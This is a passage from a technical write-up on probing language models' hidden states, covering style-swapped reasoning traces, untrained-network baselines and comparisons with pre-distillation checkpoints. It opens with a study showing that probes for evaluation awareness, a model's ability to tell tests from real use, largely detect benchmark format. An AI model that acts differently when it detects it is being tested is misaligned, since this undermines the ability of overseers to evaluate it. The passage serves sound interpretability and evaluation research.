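The clearest application of this design concerns evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers had trained probes to separate benchmark questions from users' requests and took the probes' accuracy as evidence of this ability. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, pointed out that benchmark questions also differ in format, since many are multiple-choice with lettered options. The probes could therefore be detecting format, which is the same difficulty that arises with probes for reasoning strategy.

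Devbunova used prompts from all four combinations of context (evaluation or deployment) and format (benchmark or casual). DeepSeek-V3 rewrote users' requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems to create the deployment prompts in benchmark format. The probes were logistic regressions on hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of the prompt. The standard probe was trained only on the two usual combinations (evaluation prompts in benchmark format and deployment prompts in casual format), and the second probe was trained on all four. The percentages are the share of prompts that each probe classified as "evaluation" at layer 24.

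| Prompts | Source | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three question sets | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | Opening lines from MuTual, a set of dialogues for testing reasoning | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual format | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
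| Deployment, benchmark format | ShareGPT messages rewritten by DeepSeek-V3 | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified the usual combinations almost perfectly, but on the two swapped cells it identified the context correctly 0% and 5.5% of the time. This is equivalent to a strategy-following rate below 3%. The results hardly changed between layers 8 and 31.

Length does not explain the failure. The median benchmark prompt had 248 characters and the median ShareGPT message had 113, so Devbunova sorted the benchmark prompts into 30 length bins and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages for each bin. This left 1,076 prompts of each kind with similar lengths.

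Tone does not explain the result either. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote casual deployment prompts in an impersonal academic tone without changing their structure, the standard probe still classified almost none of them as "evaluation". Different components of style can therefore affect a probe very differently. Tests on a distilled student could usefully vary layout and phrasing separately, which takes eight versions of each problem instead of four.

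Some of the benchmark-format rewrites at first contained an answer, for instance in a field marked "Answer:". The standard probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as "evaluation" before Devbunova removed the answers, and 94–95% afterwards. The effect may have been so large because benchmark questions don't normally include their answers, and the probe used the last token, where an answer is likely to be. Without the clean-up, the probe would have seemed much less dependent on format than it was.

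### Does the second probe detect context?

The design doesn't establish Devbunova's conclusion that the probe trained on all four cells learned the underlying concept, because all of the deployment prompts and none of the evaluation prompts come from ShareGPT. The source therefore still predicts the label perfectly, as in the earlier experiment with LogiQA, ARC and αNLI, even though format no longer does. The probe could succeed by detecting the kinds of things people ask a chatbot, even after DeepSeek-V3 has turned them into multiple-choice questions.

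Length may also help. Devbunova matched lengths only for the standard contrast. The opening lines from MuTual are shorter than the ShareGPT messages, and the benchmark-format rewrites are slightly longer than real benchmark questions, so evaluation prompts tend to be shorter within each format.

The prompts in the casual evaluation cell also contain little to indicate that anyone is being evaluated, because each is the first line of a dialogue without the question that follows it in the test. Devbunova calls this cell an approximation. The standard probe's 0% on it may therefore be a reasonable answer, and the second probe's 100% is more likely to come from recognising the source. The 94.5% on rewritten deployment prompts is better evidence, because those prompts have a clear intended context.

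Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, had open models themselves classify the same four kinds of prompts. The best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491, because both relied on format. The near-perfect second probe may have scored higher because the hidden states hold information about context that the models don't use when they answer, or because the probe learned from its labels which sources count as evaluation.

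Nayan and colleagues also report a result that seems to favour the probes. A probe they fitted on another set of questions, about whether a model is under oversight, kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on reworded versions of held-out questions, so it did not depend on exact wording. The same rewording reduced Gemma 2 9B's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. But the rewording did not give evaluation prompts the typical style of deployment prompts, or the reverse, so other differences between the two groups could have remained.

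Experimenters can vary reasoning strategy independently of source more easily than they can vary evaluation context. A user's message to a chatbot and a benchmark question come from different sources almost by definition, but many problems can be solved either by splitting them into cases or by working backwards. An experimenter can therefore use the same problems for all four combinations of strategy and source.

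The opposite confound, in which a style classifier relies on content, shows how much this crossing matters. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, trained classifiers to tell English Bible translations apart and varied how many passages the translations had in common. They define the overlap as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)},$$

where $C$ is the passage and $S$ the translation. At $\alpha = 0$ each passage appears in only one translation, so its content gives away the label, and at $\alpha = 1$ every passage appears in all of them. With two translations, a classifier trained at $\alpha=0$ was 94.9% accurate on similar data but only 55.3% accurate at $\alpha=1$, where chance is 50%. A classifier trained at $\alpha=1$ scored between 85% and 89% at every level.

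Training at $\alpha = 0.8$ gave the same 86.7% on fully shared passages as training at $\alpha = 1$, while training at 0.4 gave 75.5%. A collection of traces may therefore not need all four versions of every problem. These results may not carry over to probes, because Liu and colleagues trained the whole network. That network could learn to discard information about content, whereas a probe has to use the hidden states as they are.

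### Can a trace backtrack without "Wait"?

Swapping styles assumes that a strategy can be defined without the words that usually express it. In practice, researchers disagree about whether this is true of backtracking. The grading instructions in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) list "explicit revision keywords" such as "Wait", "However" and "Alternatively" first among the signs of backtracking in mathematics, followed by abrupt changes of method and corrections of earlier steps. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) defines backtracking as updating or abandoning an earlier hypothesis and changing direction, and its annotation instructions exclude simple contrast words unless they mark an actual correction.

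The labeling rule determines whether a style swap is possible. If a keyword alone is enough for the label, then "Wait, this also follows from symmetry" counts as backtracking even though it retracts nothing. No text can then have the style of backtracking without belonging to the category, so one of the four style-and-strategy cells is empty by definition.

The best argument for separating strategy from wording comes from models that reason in a series of hidden vectors instead of words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies such models. It counts an instance as backtracking if one answer leads for at least three consecutive steps, and a different answer later leads for at least three and becomes the final one. One version of the model backtracked in 32% of instances. In 72% of these cases, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning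 to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. One would expect this pattern if the model first favoured a superficial match and then rejected it.

For a distilled student that reasons in writing, some wording is arguably part of the strategy. A reader can't recognise a retraction unless something in the text marks it. A word like "Wait" may also help cause the retraction, since each token the student writes changes the probabilities of the next ones, and a correction probably becomes more likely after "Wait". On this view, deleting "Wait" from a trace removes part of the reasoning process as well as the style.

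This argument shows that a written strategy needs some wording, but the same strategy can be worded in different ways. For example, "The value 12 fails the second equation, which leaves only the other root" retracts an earlier step without any of the usual keywords. A style swap only requires the strategy to be separable from particular wording. It replaces the teacher's typical markers with others, and a reader should still be able to recognise the strategy. The 95% probe from the invented example is of interest only if it can still detect the strategy after the swap.

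For some categories even this is impossible. Direct mapping, one of the eight operations Jeong and colleagues labelled, turns a phrase such as "$x$ is greater than 3" into $x>3$, and nobody can write that step without symbols. A two-by-two design is much better suited to comparing cases with backward work, or deduction with backtracking, than to studying categories partly defined by their notation.

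A distilled student can also use the wording of backtracking without its function. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B on traces about chemical reactions by Kimi K3, a larger open model. Before distillation, every Qwen3-8B trace contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". After distillation, 13% did, close to the teacher's 11%. When Aneesh and colleagues asked the distilled student to consider alternatives, the frequency of these phrases rose from 0.27 to 0.66 per 1,000 tokens, but its answers did not become more accurate.

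Aneesh and colleagues take this as a sign that the student can imitate reconsidering without doing it constructively. Alternatively, the student could have actually reconsidered and reached equally good answers. They call the phrase count a "surface measure", and a probe trained on labels derived from it would have the same ambiguity.

### Keeping the solution the same

A rewriter has to change a trace's style without changing how the solution proceeds. Language models can do this at scale, but they don't always follow the instructions. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B rewrote reasoning traces by Google's Gemini in Qwen's own style. The prompt required Qwen to keep the logic and final answer of the Gemini trace while matching the tone, verbosity and structure of a sample of its own writing, up to 500 characters long.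 GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did not follow this prompt well and needed one with different wording.

A matching final answer is weak evidence that two traces use the same reasoning, since a proof by cases and a backward proof can establish the same statement. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) also compares the steps. It rewrites traces in concise and verbose forms and represents each arithmetic trace as a graph, with a node for each intermediate calculation and arrows showing which results that calculation uses. Two traces are equivalent if they contain the same calculations with the same values and dependencies.

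Such a graph may miss a change of strategy, because a backward proof and a forward proof can contain the same steps with the same logical dependencies and differ only in their order. To make traces harder for a student model to learn from, *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) uses GPT-4o to move each intermediate conclusion in front of the reasoning that supports it, while keeping the information intact. In a study of backward reasoning, a rewrite like that could change the property being studied, so the check also has to cover the order of steps.

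Automatic checks can also favour one style. Wang and Reid used two checks, a small classifier based partly on the graph and a language model that judged whether two traces were equivalent. On one set of GSM8K rewrites, the classifier accepted 28.8% of concise versions but only 12.9% of verbose ones. The language model tended to make the opposite error, accepting verbose versions more readily. Using either check alone would therefore leave each style with a different set of problems.

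An experimenter can avoid this by keeping a problem only if all four of its versions pass. If each version independently has an 80% chance of passing, only 41% of problems remain. Generating several candidates for each version can reduce this loss. Wang and Reid generated four concise and four verbose candidates per trace from each rewriter and obtained a usable pair for about 98% of traces.

People should also check a sample without knowing which strategy or style the experimenter intended. One group can name the strategy and another the style. Choo and colleagues list as a limitation that language models both wrote and screened their misleading requests. A model checking a text may rely on the same cue words as the model that wrote it.

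Errors in the rewrites limit the rate a probe can reach. Suppose the rewriter turns 10% of backward proofs into proofs by cases when it arranges them in blocks, and the check misses this. A perfect strategy probe would label those texts "cases", and the experimenter would wrongly count them as following style. The probe's rate on that cell would be 90%, with the 10-point shortfall caused by the rewriter rather than the student.

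Two simpler checks follow from Devbunova's experience. Within each style, the texts for both strategies should have similar lengths, and no rewrite should contain information missing from the original. For reasoning traces, the most damaging leak would be the name of the strategy. A rewriter told to preserve a case split may well begin with "We split into cases".

### The rewriter's own style

If only the swapped texts are rewritten, a trace's layout and whether it was rewritten together predict its strategy. Among traces in blocks, the originals are all proofs by cases and the rewrites are all backward proofs, while the reverse is true among traces in prose. Neither cue predicts the strategy alone, so a linear probe couldn't use them if the student represented them only as two separate directions. But the student's layers are nonlinear, so its hidden states may well represent the combination,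 which a linear probe could use.

Even very simple methods can recognise rewritten text. Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026), in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, trained a classifier on short sequences of text to distinguish mathematical problems written by people from versions reworded by a language model. It reached an AUROC of 0.880 on problems it had not seen in training. It also detected rewrites by a model from another company (0.804), although its training data contained none. Rewrites from an unrelated prompt were harder to detect (0.676). A language model already wrote the teacher's traces, so rewrites could differ less from the originals in that case.

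Such traces of the rewriter can have large effects. Habibullah and colleagues trained two models to find different versions of the same problem. They trained the first on pairs that a language model wrote using the benchmark's own prompt, and the second on pairs that algebra software had verified. The first led by 45.33 percentage points on a benchmark whose target texts also came from a language model, but by only 9.74 points on problems people had published in two languages. Training on language-model rewrites from an unrelated prompt recovered 29.85 of the 45.33 points. Training on versions machine-translated into another language and back recovered only 1.76 points, which suggests that most of the effect came from the way language models write.

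The remedy is to have the same model rewrite all four combinations of strategy and style, including proofs by cases that stay in blocks and backward proofs that stay in prose. Any drop in the probe's accuracy on these two unswapped combinations then measures the effect of rewriting itself. If accuracy on them falls from 95% to 85%, rewriting is enough to explain a loss of about 10 points on the swapped texts.

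Using the same model in every cell does not fully remove the problem, because the instructions still differ between cells. In the benchmark that Habibullah and colleagues studied, one model wrote both the correct and the deliberately wrong matches, and their classifier still separated them with an AUROC of 0.750. So it makes sense to fit a text-only baseline on the same data as the probe and compute its strategy-following rate too. If the baseline also reaches 30% on the swapped texts, the probe's 30% is no evidence that the student represents strategy beyond the wording.

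### Texts the student would not write

A student that has learned to write cases in blocks may never have processed a proof by cases in the teacher's backward style, so its hidden states on such a text could be unusual for reasons unrelated to strategy. Wang and Reid found an extreme sign of this in a pilot test with speculative decoding, in which one model proposes tokens and a target model accepts or rejects them according to its own probabilities. The target model rejected the first token of all 335 verbose rewrites, even when the proposing model had the same weights and differed only in its prompt. The result doesn't show how unusual the rest of each rewrite was.

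The distillation loss, averaged over a text's tokens, is a fuller measure of how unfamiliar the text is to the student. Swapped texts will usually have a higher loss than the teacher's traces, partly because the student has learned which style goes with which strategy. The experimenter can compute the strategy-following rate separately for swapped texts whose loss is in the normal range. If the rate is low only for the texts with the highest loss, unfamiliarity is a likely reason.

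A low rate of correct classification on swapped texts is harder to interpret than a high one. The probe may fail because it relies on style, or because the unfamiliar combination produces hidden states far from anything in its training data. A probe that classifies most swapped texts correctly in both cells has done so despite that unfamiliarity.

In another part of their study, Wang and Reid avoided rewriting. They sampled each of 25 models many times on the same question and paired a shorter solution with a longer one that followed the same plan, so both solutions were the model's own. The pairing mattered because one model's longer solutions, which were mostly attempts at harder problems, were less accurate overall, with a correlation of −0.25 between length and accuracy. The correlation disappeared once the plan was held constant.

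For a distilled student, the equivalent is to search the teacher's traces for natural swaps, where one strategy appears in the style that usually goes with another. Jeong and colleagues tested their probe on similar cases, steps that contained a competing operation's vocabulary. If style matches strategy in 95% of traces, 1,000 traces contain about 50 exceptions. These exceptions may be unusual in other ways too, for example if the teacher breaks the pattern mainly on difficult problems.

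Labelling errors do more harm here than in ordinary probing because they create false exceptions. Suppose the labeller gets the strategy wrong in 5% of traces, regardless of style. On average, 47.5 of the 950 typical traces will then look like exceptions, as will 47.5 of the 50 real exceptions. Half of the apparent swaps are therefore mistakes, and a probe that identified every strategy correctly would agree with their labels only half the time. Researchers need to check every apparent exception by hand before computing a rate from them.

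## What does a randomly initialised network show?

A style swap changes the texts and keeps the student. A comparison with a randomly initialised network keeps the texts and replaces the student.

Probes on untrained networks often do better than chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights and averaged each sentence's hidden states. A simple probe on these averages predicted with some success whether a sentence was positive or negative. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures.

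### How random layers pass on words

Before its first layer, a network looks up a vector for each token. In an untrained network these vectors are random, but a given token always gets the same one. Random vectors with thousands of numbers are almost perpendicular to each other, so a probe can tell tokens apart even though their vectors mean nothing.

Suppose each vector $e_w$ has length 1 and $d$ numbers, and an experimenter averages the vectors of a trace with $T$ tokens. If "Case" occurs $n$ times and all other tokens differ from each other, then

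$$e_{\text{Case}}^\top\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_{w_t}\Big) \approx \frac{n}{T} \pm \frac{\sqrt{T-n}}{T\sqrt{d}}.$$

The first term is the frequency of "Case", and the second is the typical interference from other tokens. If "Case" occurs twice in 100 tokens and each vector has 5,120 numbers, the frequency is 0.02 and the interference is about 0.0014, so a linear probe can read the frequency almost exactly. The average is a bag of words in another form, which probably explains the result on film reviews.

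Random layers preserve much of this information. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the state it receives, so a token's own vector survives. Attention normally gives some earlier positions more weight than others, but with small random weights it treats them almost equally. Leaving out normalisation and the other parts of the layer, the state at position $t$ is then roughly

$$h_t \approx e_{w_t} + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j \le t} M e_{w_j},$$

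where $M$ is a random matrix. The sum is a faint bag of words for the text so far, with little information about word order. It also reveals the position, because if every text begins with the same token, that token's share of the sum is $1/t$.

A probe can use these random vectors only for tokens that appeared in its training data. The vectors for "therefore" and "hence" are no more alike than those for "therefore" and "banana", so learning a category for one doesn't help the probe classify the other.

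### Which weights are random?

Experimenters can randomise all the weights or only some of them, and the comparison means something different in each case.

| Comparison network | What it keeps from training | What the student's lead over it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Only the division of text into tokens | All of the student's training |
| Trained token vectors, random layers above | Similarities between words, such as "therefore" and "hence" | What the layers learned about words in context |
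| One block of layers reset | Everything outside that block | The block's contribution, plus any disruption to later layers |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists alternatives to full randomisation, including resetting single blocks, using partly trained checkpoints and randomly rotating the hidden states. Rotation can test claims about individual dimensions, but it is no use for testing an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can rotate its weights to match.

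Some controls called "random" don't involve an untrained network. Yu and colleagues multiplied trained hidden states by a random matrix that compressed them to 64 numbers. The result still depends on training, and they present it as a test of compression rather than a chance baseline. Jeong and colleagues used random labels and random positions in the trace as their random baselines.

Experimenters should test several random networks, because a single one may be unusually good or bad. If the student beats every random network, the p-value reaches 0.05 only with at least 19 of them, by the same calculation used for the random steering directions. When the gap between the student and the random networks is large, a handful is enough to show that the random networks barely differ from each other.

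### Untrained networks and grammar

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a sentence word by word, on language modelling, translation and other tasks, and left two others untrained. They then used MLP probes to predict each word's part of speech and its supertag, one of 1,327 labels that describe a word's grammatical role in its sentence. The table gives accuracies for the best layer.

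| | Parts of speech, all probe data | Supertags, all probe data | Parts of speech, 1% of data | Supertags, 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label for each word | 89.9% | 71.6% | 81.8% | 62.3% |
| Better of two untrained networks | 93.8% | 85.4% | 79.5% | 62.0% |
| Best trained network | 97.0% | 93.1% | 94.8% | 83.9% |

When trained on all the data, the probe on the untrained network scored within about 3 points of the probe on the best of the trained networks for parts of speech, and within about 8 for supertags. When trained on 1% of the data, it scored lower than a baseline that gives each word its most common label. Zhang and Bowman suggest that the probe on the untrained network identifies a word's neighbours and memorises which combinations go with which label, and that this takes many examples.

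Probes trained to identify neighbouring words from a hidden state did better on untrained networks than on any trained one. If grammar probes relied only on neighbouring words, they should also have done best on the untrained networks, but they did worse there than on the best trained ones. Training therefore made grammar easier to read from the hidden state and neighbouring words harder.

In their results, parts of speech were easier to predict from the first layer than from the second even in the untrained networks (93.7% against 90.5% for one of them), so a peak at one layer can come from the architecture. Training can also lower a score. One network that had learned to reproduce its input sentences scored 70.7% at its second layer, far below the untrained network's 90.5%. An untrained network's score is therefore not a lower limit, and a distilled student that scores below it may simply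 have discarded details of wording.

Wieting and Kiela (2019) combined trained word vectors with random networks in *No Training Required*. On ten sentence-level tasks, such as judging sentiment or similarity, the best random network averaged 1.7 points below InferSent, a network trained on labelled sentence pairs. It averaged 0.4 points above SkipThought, which took about a month to train, though SkipThought used older word vectors.

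In the probing results, a trained encoder beat the random ones at detecting word order but not at identifying words. The simplest random method, which ignores word order, identified which of 1,000 words a sentence contained with 97.1% accuracy, against 93.5% for InferSent and 79.9% for SkipThought, both of which are trained. It scored 49.8%, about chance, at detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. On that task, the best random network that processes words in order scored 62.9%, and SkipThought scored 69.4%. A reasoning category that depends on the order of steps should therefore show a larger gap between trained and random networks than one that depends on vocabulary.

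### Accuracy and description length

Voita and Titov also kept trained word vectors, from ELMo, and replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. They compared the random network with the trained one by accuracy and by description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the hidden states. The figures for trained and random layers are from the first layer above the word vectors, and the description lengths were computed with the online code.

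| Label | Accuracy: word vectors / random layer / trained layer | Kilobits: word vectors / random layer / trained layer |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% / 95.7% / 97.8% | 462 / 294 / 192 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9% / 77.6% / 86.4% | 1,149 / 1,081 / 570 |
| Grammatical relation | 80.9% / 90.3% / 94.0% | 175 / 106 / 74 |
| Semantic role, such as agent | 81.1% / 84.4% / 91.9% | 381 / 365 / 212 |

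For parts of speech, probe accuracy is only 2.1 points lower on the random layer than on the trained layer, but description length is 53% greater. Voita and Titov conclude that description length separates trained from random networks more clearly than accuracy does. Part of this contrast arises because the accuracy gap is given in points and the description length gap as a percentage. The error rate nearly doubles, from 2.2% to 4.3%. On four of their seven tasks, the error rate rises by a larger factor than the description length does.

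The stronger argument for description length is that it accounts for how much data a probe needs, and Zhang and Bowman's results also depended on the amount of data. But the result depends on which code is used. For types of phrase, the random layer's saving over word vectors is 12% of the trained layer's with the online code and 53% with the variational code, which instead counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. An experimenter with a few hundred labelled traces should expect untrained networks to do badly partly because the probe has so little data, and should report scores for several amounts of data.

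Voita and Titov also found that the second random layer gave almost the same results as the first. In the trained network, the code for parts of speech was longer for the second layer (216 kilobits) than for the first.

### Random transformers

Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) ran the comparison on transformers in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*. They used 247 tasks in 42 languages, with 2,000 training sentences per task. In each task, a probe predicts a property such as the tense of a verb or the case of a noun.

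| Average accuracy | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| Trained token vectors, random layers | 73.5% | 74.7% |
| All weights random | 67.0% | 70.1% |
| Most common label | 41.0% | 41.0% |

Acs and colleagues report that probes on the random networks scored about as well as probes on those networks' token vectors, taken before the first layer. Shuffling the sentence or hiding nearby words changed the random networks' scores by less than a point. The probes therefore relied almost entirely on the identity of the target word. In a separate comparison, probes on the trained token vectors alone scored 80% for mBERT and 82.2% for XLM-RoBERTa, so the random layers may have obscured some of that information.

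Context did help in Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs, where probe accuracy on supertags rose from 71.6% on the word vectors to 85.4% one layer up. One likely reason is that an LSTM's state depends most on recent words, while random attention blends the whole sentence. Another is that the probes could memorise word combinations from about 50,000 sentences.

Acs and colleagues decided against random networks as baselines because such networks rely on word identity. For a probe on reasoning categories, that reliance makes the comparison informative, since word identity is one of the rival explanations. A text-only baseline tests that explanation more directly and is often harder to beat. The untrained network also provides a check on the probe itself, because the probe receives the same number of values from the same architecture and can use position in the same way.

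### Recent uses

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, looked for concepts in individual dimensions of hidden states, without training a probe. They took 175 groups of 50 words, such as animals or emotions, and tested how well the sign of each dimension (positive or negative) separated a group from the rest of the vocabulary. A group counted as discoverable if its best dimension scored at least 0.75. Qwen 3.5-4B had an average score of 0.801 when trained and 0.608 with random weights, and none of the 175 groups was discoverable in the random version. The results for Gemma 3-4B were similar, but 11 groups were discoverable in an untrained Mistral 7B.

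The untrained network's score of 0.608 is probably chance. It is the best score among 2,560 dimensions, and with 50 words, luck alone would give a best score of about 0.63, well above 0.5. An untrained network is unlikely to do better, since its vector for "tiger" has no relation to its vector for "lion". The control supports the claim that these groupings come from training, but it used only one random seed and single words without context. A fitted probe can combine all the dimensions and memorise words, so the untrained network's low score doesn't mean that a probe on its reasoning traces would fail.

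*Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) is closer to the study of reasoning. Its probe predicts how the tool calls in an AI agent's run, such as searches or commands, depend on each other. On 105 runs, a probe on a Qwen3-32B with random weights scored 0.755. Its margin over random labels was 0.159, which was statistically significant. This would count as a success by the usual standards for control tasks, even though the network had not been trained.

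Position explains the result, since a classifier that received only positions scored 0.792, higher than any version of the untrained network. A probe on the untrained token vectors scored 0.533, about chance, so position information only became available in the layers above. The paper attributes this to the model's position encoding, which acts inside attention. Even an untrained network can therefore show the rise from chance seen earlier with Qwen3-14B. The study then applied conditional probing to both the trained and the untrained network, with position as the baseline.

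An untrained network would be especially useful for testing powerful probes. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), an attention probe, which learns how to weight and combine the states of many tokens, predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers with 87.98% accuracy, compared with 31.85% for a linear probe. With random labels, the attention probe scored 28.24%, and the paper concludes that the probe reads out information instead of doing further computation. But no probe can predict random labels on new questions better than chance, however much it can compute. Training the same attention probe on an R1 with random weights would measure how well the probe can work out the answer from the words of the trace.

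### Two strategies and a gap of 35 points

In the invented example, a probe on the student separates case-splitting from backward traces with 95% accuracy. Suppose the experimenter averages hidden states over each trace, and a probe on an untrained copy of the student scores 92%. The words "Case" and "suffices" are then nearly enough to tell the teacher's traces apart, and the architecture carries information about them into the hidden states without any training. The student might still represent case-splitting however it is worded, but these traces can't show whether it does, because the probe would score about 95% either way.

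Now suppose the experimenter uses only the hidden state at the last token, and every trace ends in the same phrase. The untrained network retains little information about the earlier words at that token, and its probe scores 60%. The student's probe still scores 95%, so training accounts for 35 points. A student that represents strategy could produce this gap, but so could one that has only learned to carry cue words forward to the last token, so the gap is weaker evidence for strategy than it looks. Their probes would give different results on style-swapped texts, where every cue word matches the style rather than the strategy.

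| Network | Teacher's usual traces | Lead over untrained network | Strategy-following rate on swapped texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60% | – | 40% |
| Student that represents only style | 95% | 35 points | 5% |
| Student that represents strategy | 95% | 35 points | 95% |

A student that represents only style is quite plausible. Ordinary pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, and after a numbered block headed "Case 1", the next heading is likely to be "Case 2". To predict this, the model has to represent that it is processing numbered blocks rather than continuous prose. The same is true for recipes and legal documents as well as proofs, so pretraining gives the model a lot of training in style and genre. The 35 points may come entirely from that training. They also combine the effects of pretraining and distillation, which only a comparison with the pre-distillation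 network can separate.

A network that kept the student's trained token vectors but had random layers above them would narrow the gap but not settle its cause. If that network scored 70%, similarities between words would explain 10 of the 35 points. The other 25 would come from what the layers learned about words in context, which includes both the layout of a proof and its logic.

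## Was the signal there before distillation?

To test whether the student learned a category from the teacher or in pretraining, an experimenter can run the same traces through the student and the checkpoint from just before distillation, then fit a probe on each model's hidden states. If both probes score the same, distillation did not make the category easier to read.

### The same text through both networks

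To find out whether the signal was there before distillation, we need to compare the student with the checkpoint it was trained from. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek trained on samples prepared with R1, that checkpoint is the base model Llama-3.1-8B. Comparing the student with the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B would mix the effects of two kinds of training. Both models also need to receive exactly the same tokens. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared four students with the models they were trained from, and gave all of them raw text without the usual chat formatting.

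Both networks process the same text, so a text-only baseline has the same score for both and cancels when the experimenter subtracts one probe's score from the other's. The subtraction does not remove differences in how well the two networks carry cue words and layout to the probed position.

Let $A$ be a probe's accuracy on the teacher's usual traces and $C$ its accuracy on a control task with random labels. With $S$ for the student and $P$ for the pre-distillation network, the gain in selectivity is

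$$G_{\text{sel}} = (A_S - C_S) - (A_P - C_P).$$

Let $F$ be the strategy-following rate, the share of style-swapped texts that a probe classifies by strategy. The gain in strategy-following is

$$G_{\text{strat}} = F_S - F_P.$$

Only the second gain, measured on swapped texts, is evidence about strategy. In the teacher's usual traces, style and strategy point to the same category, so a student gains as much from becoming more sensitive to numbered blocks as to case-splitting. Subtracting the control score does not separate the two, because the control uses random labels and so measures memorisation, not style. In swapped texts, style and strategy point to different categories, so a stronger strategy signal raises the rate and a stronger style signal lowers it.

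The strategy-following rate can still mislead, because it also rises when the style signal gets weaker. Under the earlier model, in which a probe's score is a strategy term plus a style term plus noise, the size $a$ of the strategy term follows from two percentages:

$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(A) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right].$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of texts into standard deviations of the noise, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64. An invented example shows three ways a student might differ from its pre-distillation network.

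| Network | Usual traces | Control task | Strategy-following rate | Strategy term $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-distillation network | 85% | 60% | 30% | 0.26 |
| Student with a stronger style signal | 95% | 60% | 13% | 0.26 |
| Student with a stronger strategy signal | 95% | 60% | 53% | 0.86 |
| Student with a weaker style signal | 70% | 60% | 50% | 0.26 |

Selectivity rises by 10 points for both students that score 95%, although only one of them represents strategy more strongly than before. The last student's strategy-following rate rises by 20 points with no change in its strategy term. An experimenter can tell this from the student's lower accuracy on the usual traces, so that accuracy should always be reported with the strategy-following rate.

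The gain in selectivity is also limited when the pre-distillation network already scores well. Jeong and colleagues' probes on Llama-3-8B, for example, would leave at most 0.042 of AUROC for distillation to add. Swapped texts leave more room for a gain, but detecting a small one requires many texts. With 400 swapped texts and rates near 30%, each rate has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so a gain of three or four points could easily be chance.

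### Retraining a probe or transferring it

The two formulas assume a new probe for each network, which measures how easily a linear classifier can read the category from that network. An experimenter could instead train one probe on the pre-distillation network and apply it unchanged to the student, which tests whether the student still represents the category in the same direction.

Tsatsos did both, with probes that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. He trained them on 450 prompts in which both classes contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". He always tested each probe on types of prompt that were absent from its training data.

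| Pre-distillation network | AUROC of its own probe | Change when transferred to the student | Change when retrained on the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | +0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | +0.023 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | +0.026 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods give changes of opposite sign. An experimenter with only the transferred probe might conclude that distillation had slightly weakened the signal, although a retrained probe reads it slightly better than before. None of the changes under transfer is clearly different from zero, but a retrained probe should still accompany every transferred one because it shows how much of the student's signal the old probe misses.

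The transferred probes worked even though the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had turned by 30° to 35°. That turn alone would have left the probes with 82% to 86% of the separation between the classes, but they kept 88% to 98%, probably because part of the turn was in directions to which the probes give no weight. A large angle between two networks' harmless-to-harmful directions is therefore poor evidence that a probe will fail.

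Transferring a probe can also shift its cut-off. Tsatsos tested his probes on a second set of prompts, which included harmless requests that sound harmful. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of these requests as harmful in the original networks and 38% to 68% in the students, although AUROC on the full second set changed by no more than 0.042. The strategy-following rate also depends on a cut-off, so a transferred probe could show a gain or loss caused only by such a shift. Refitting the cut-off on the student's usual traces would reduce this problem.

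These probes concern requests rather than reasoning, and the second set of prompts suggests that they rely partly on wording. On those prompts, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of only 0.669, against 0.640 for a text-only classifier. Probes that read cue words and probes that read strategy can both still work after distillation, so successful transfer is not evidence for one over the other.

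### Text that only the student would write

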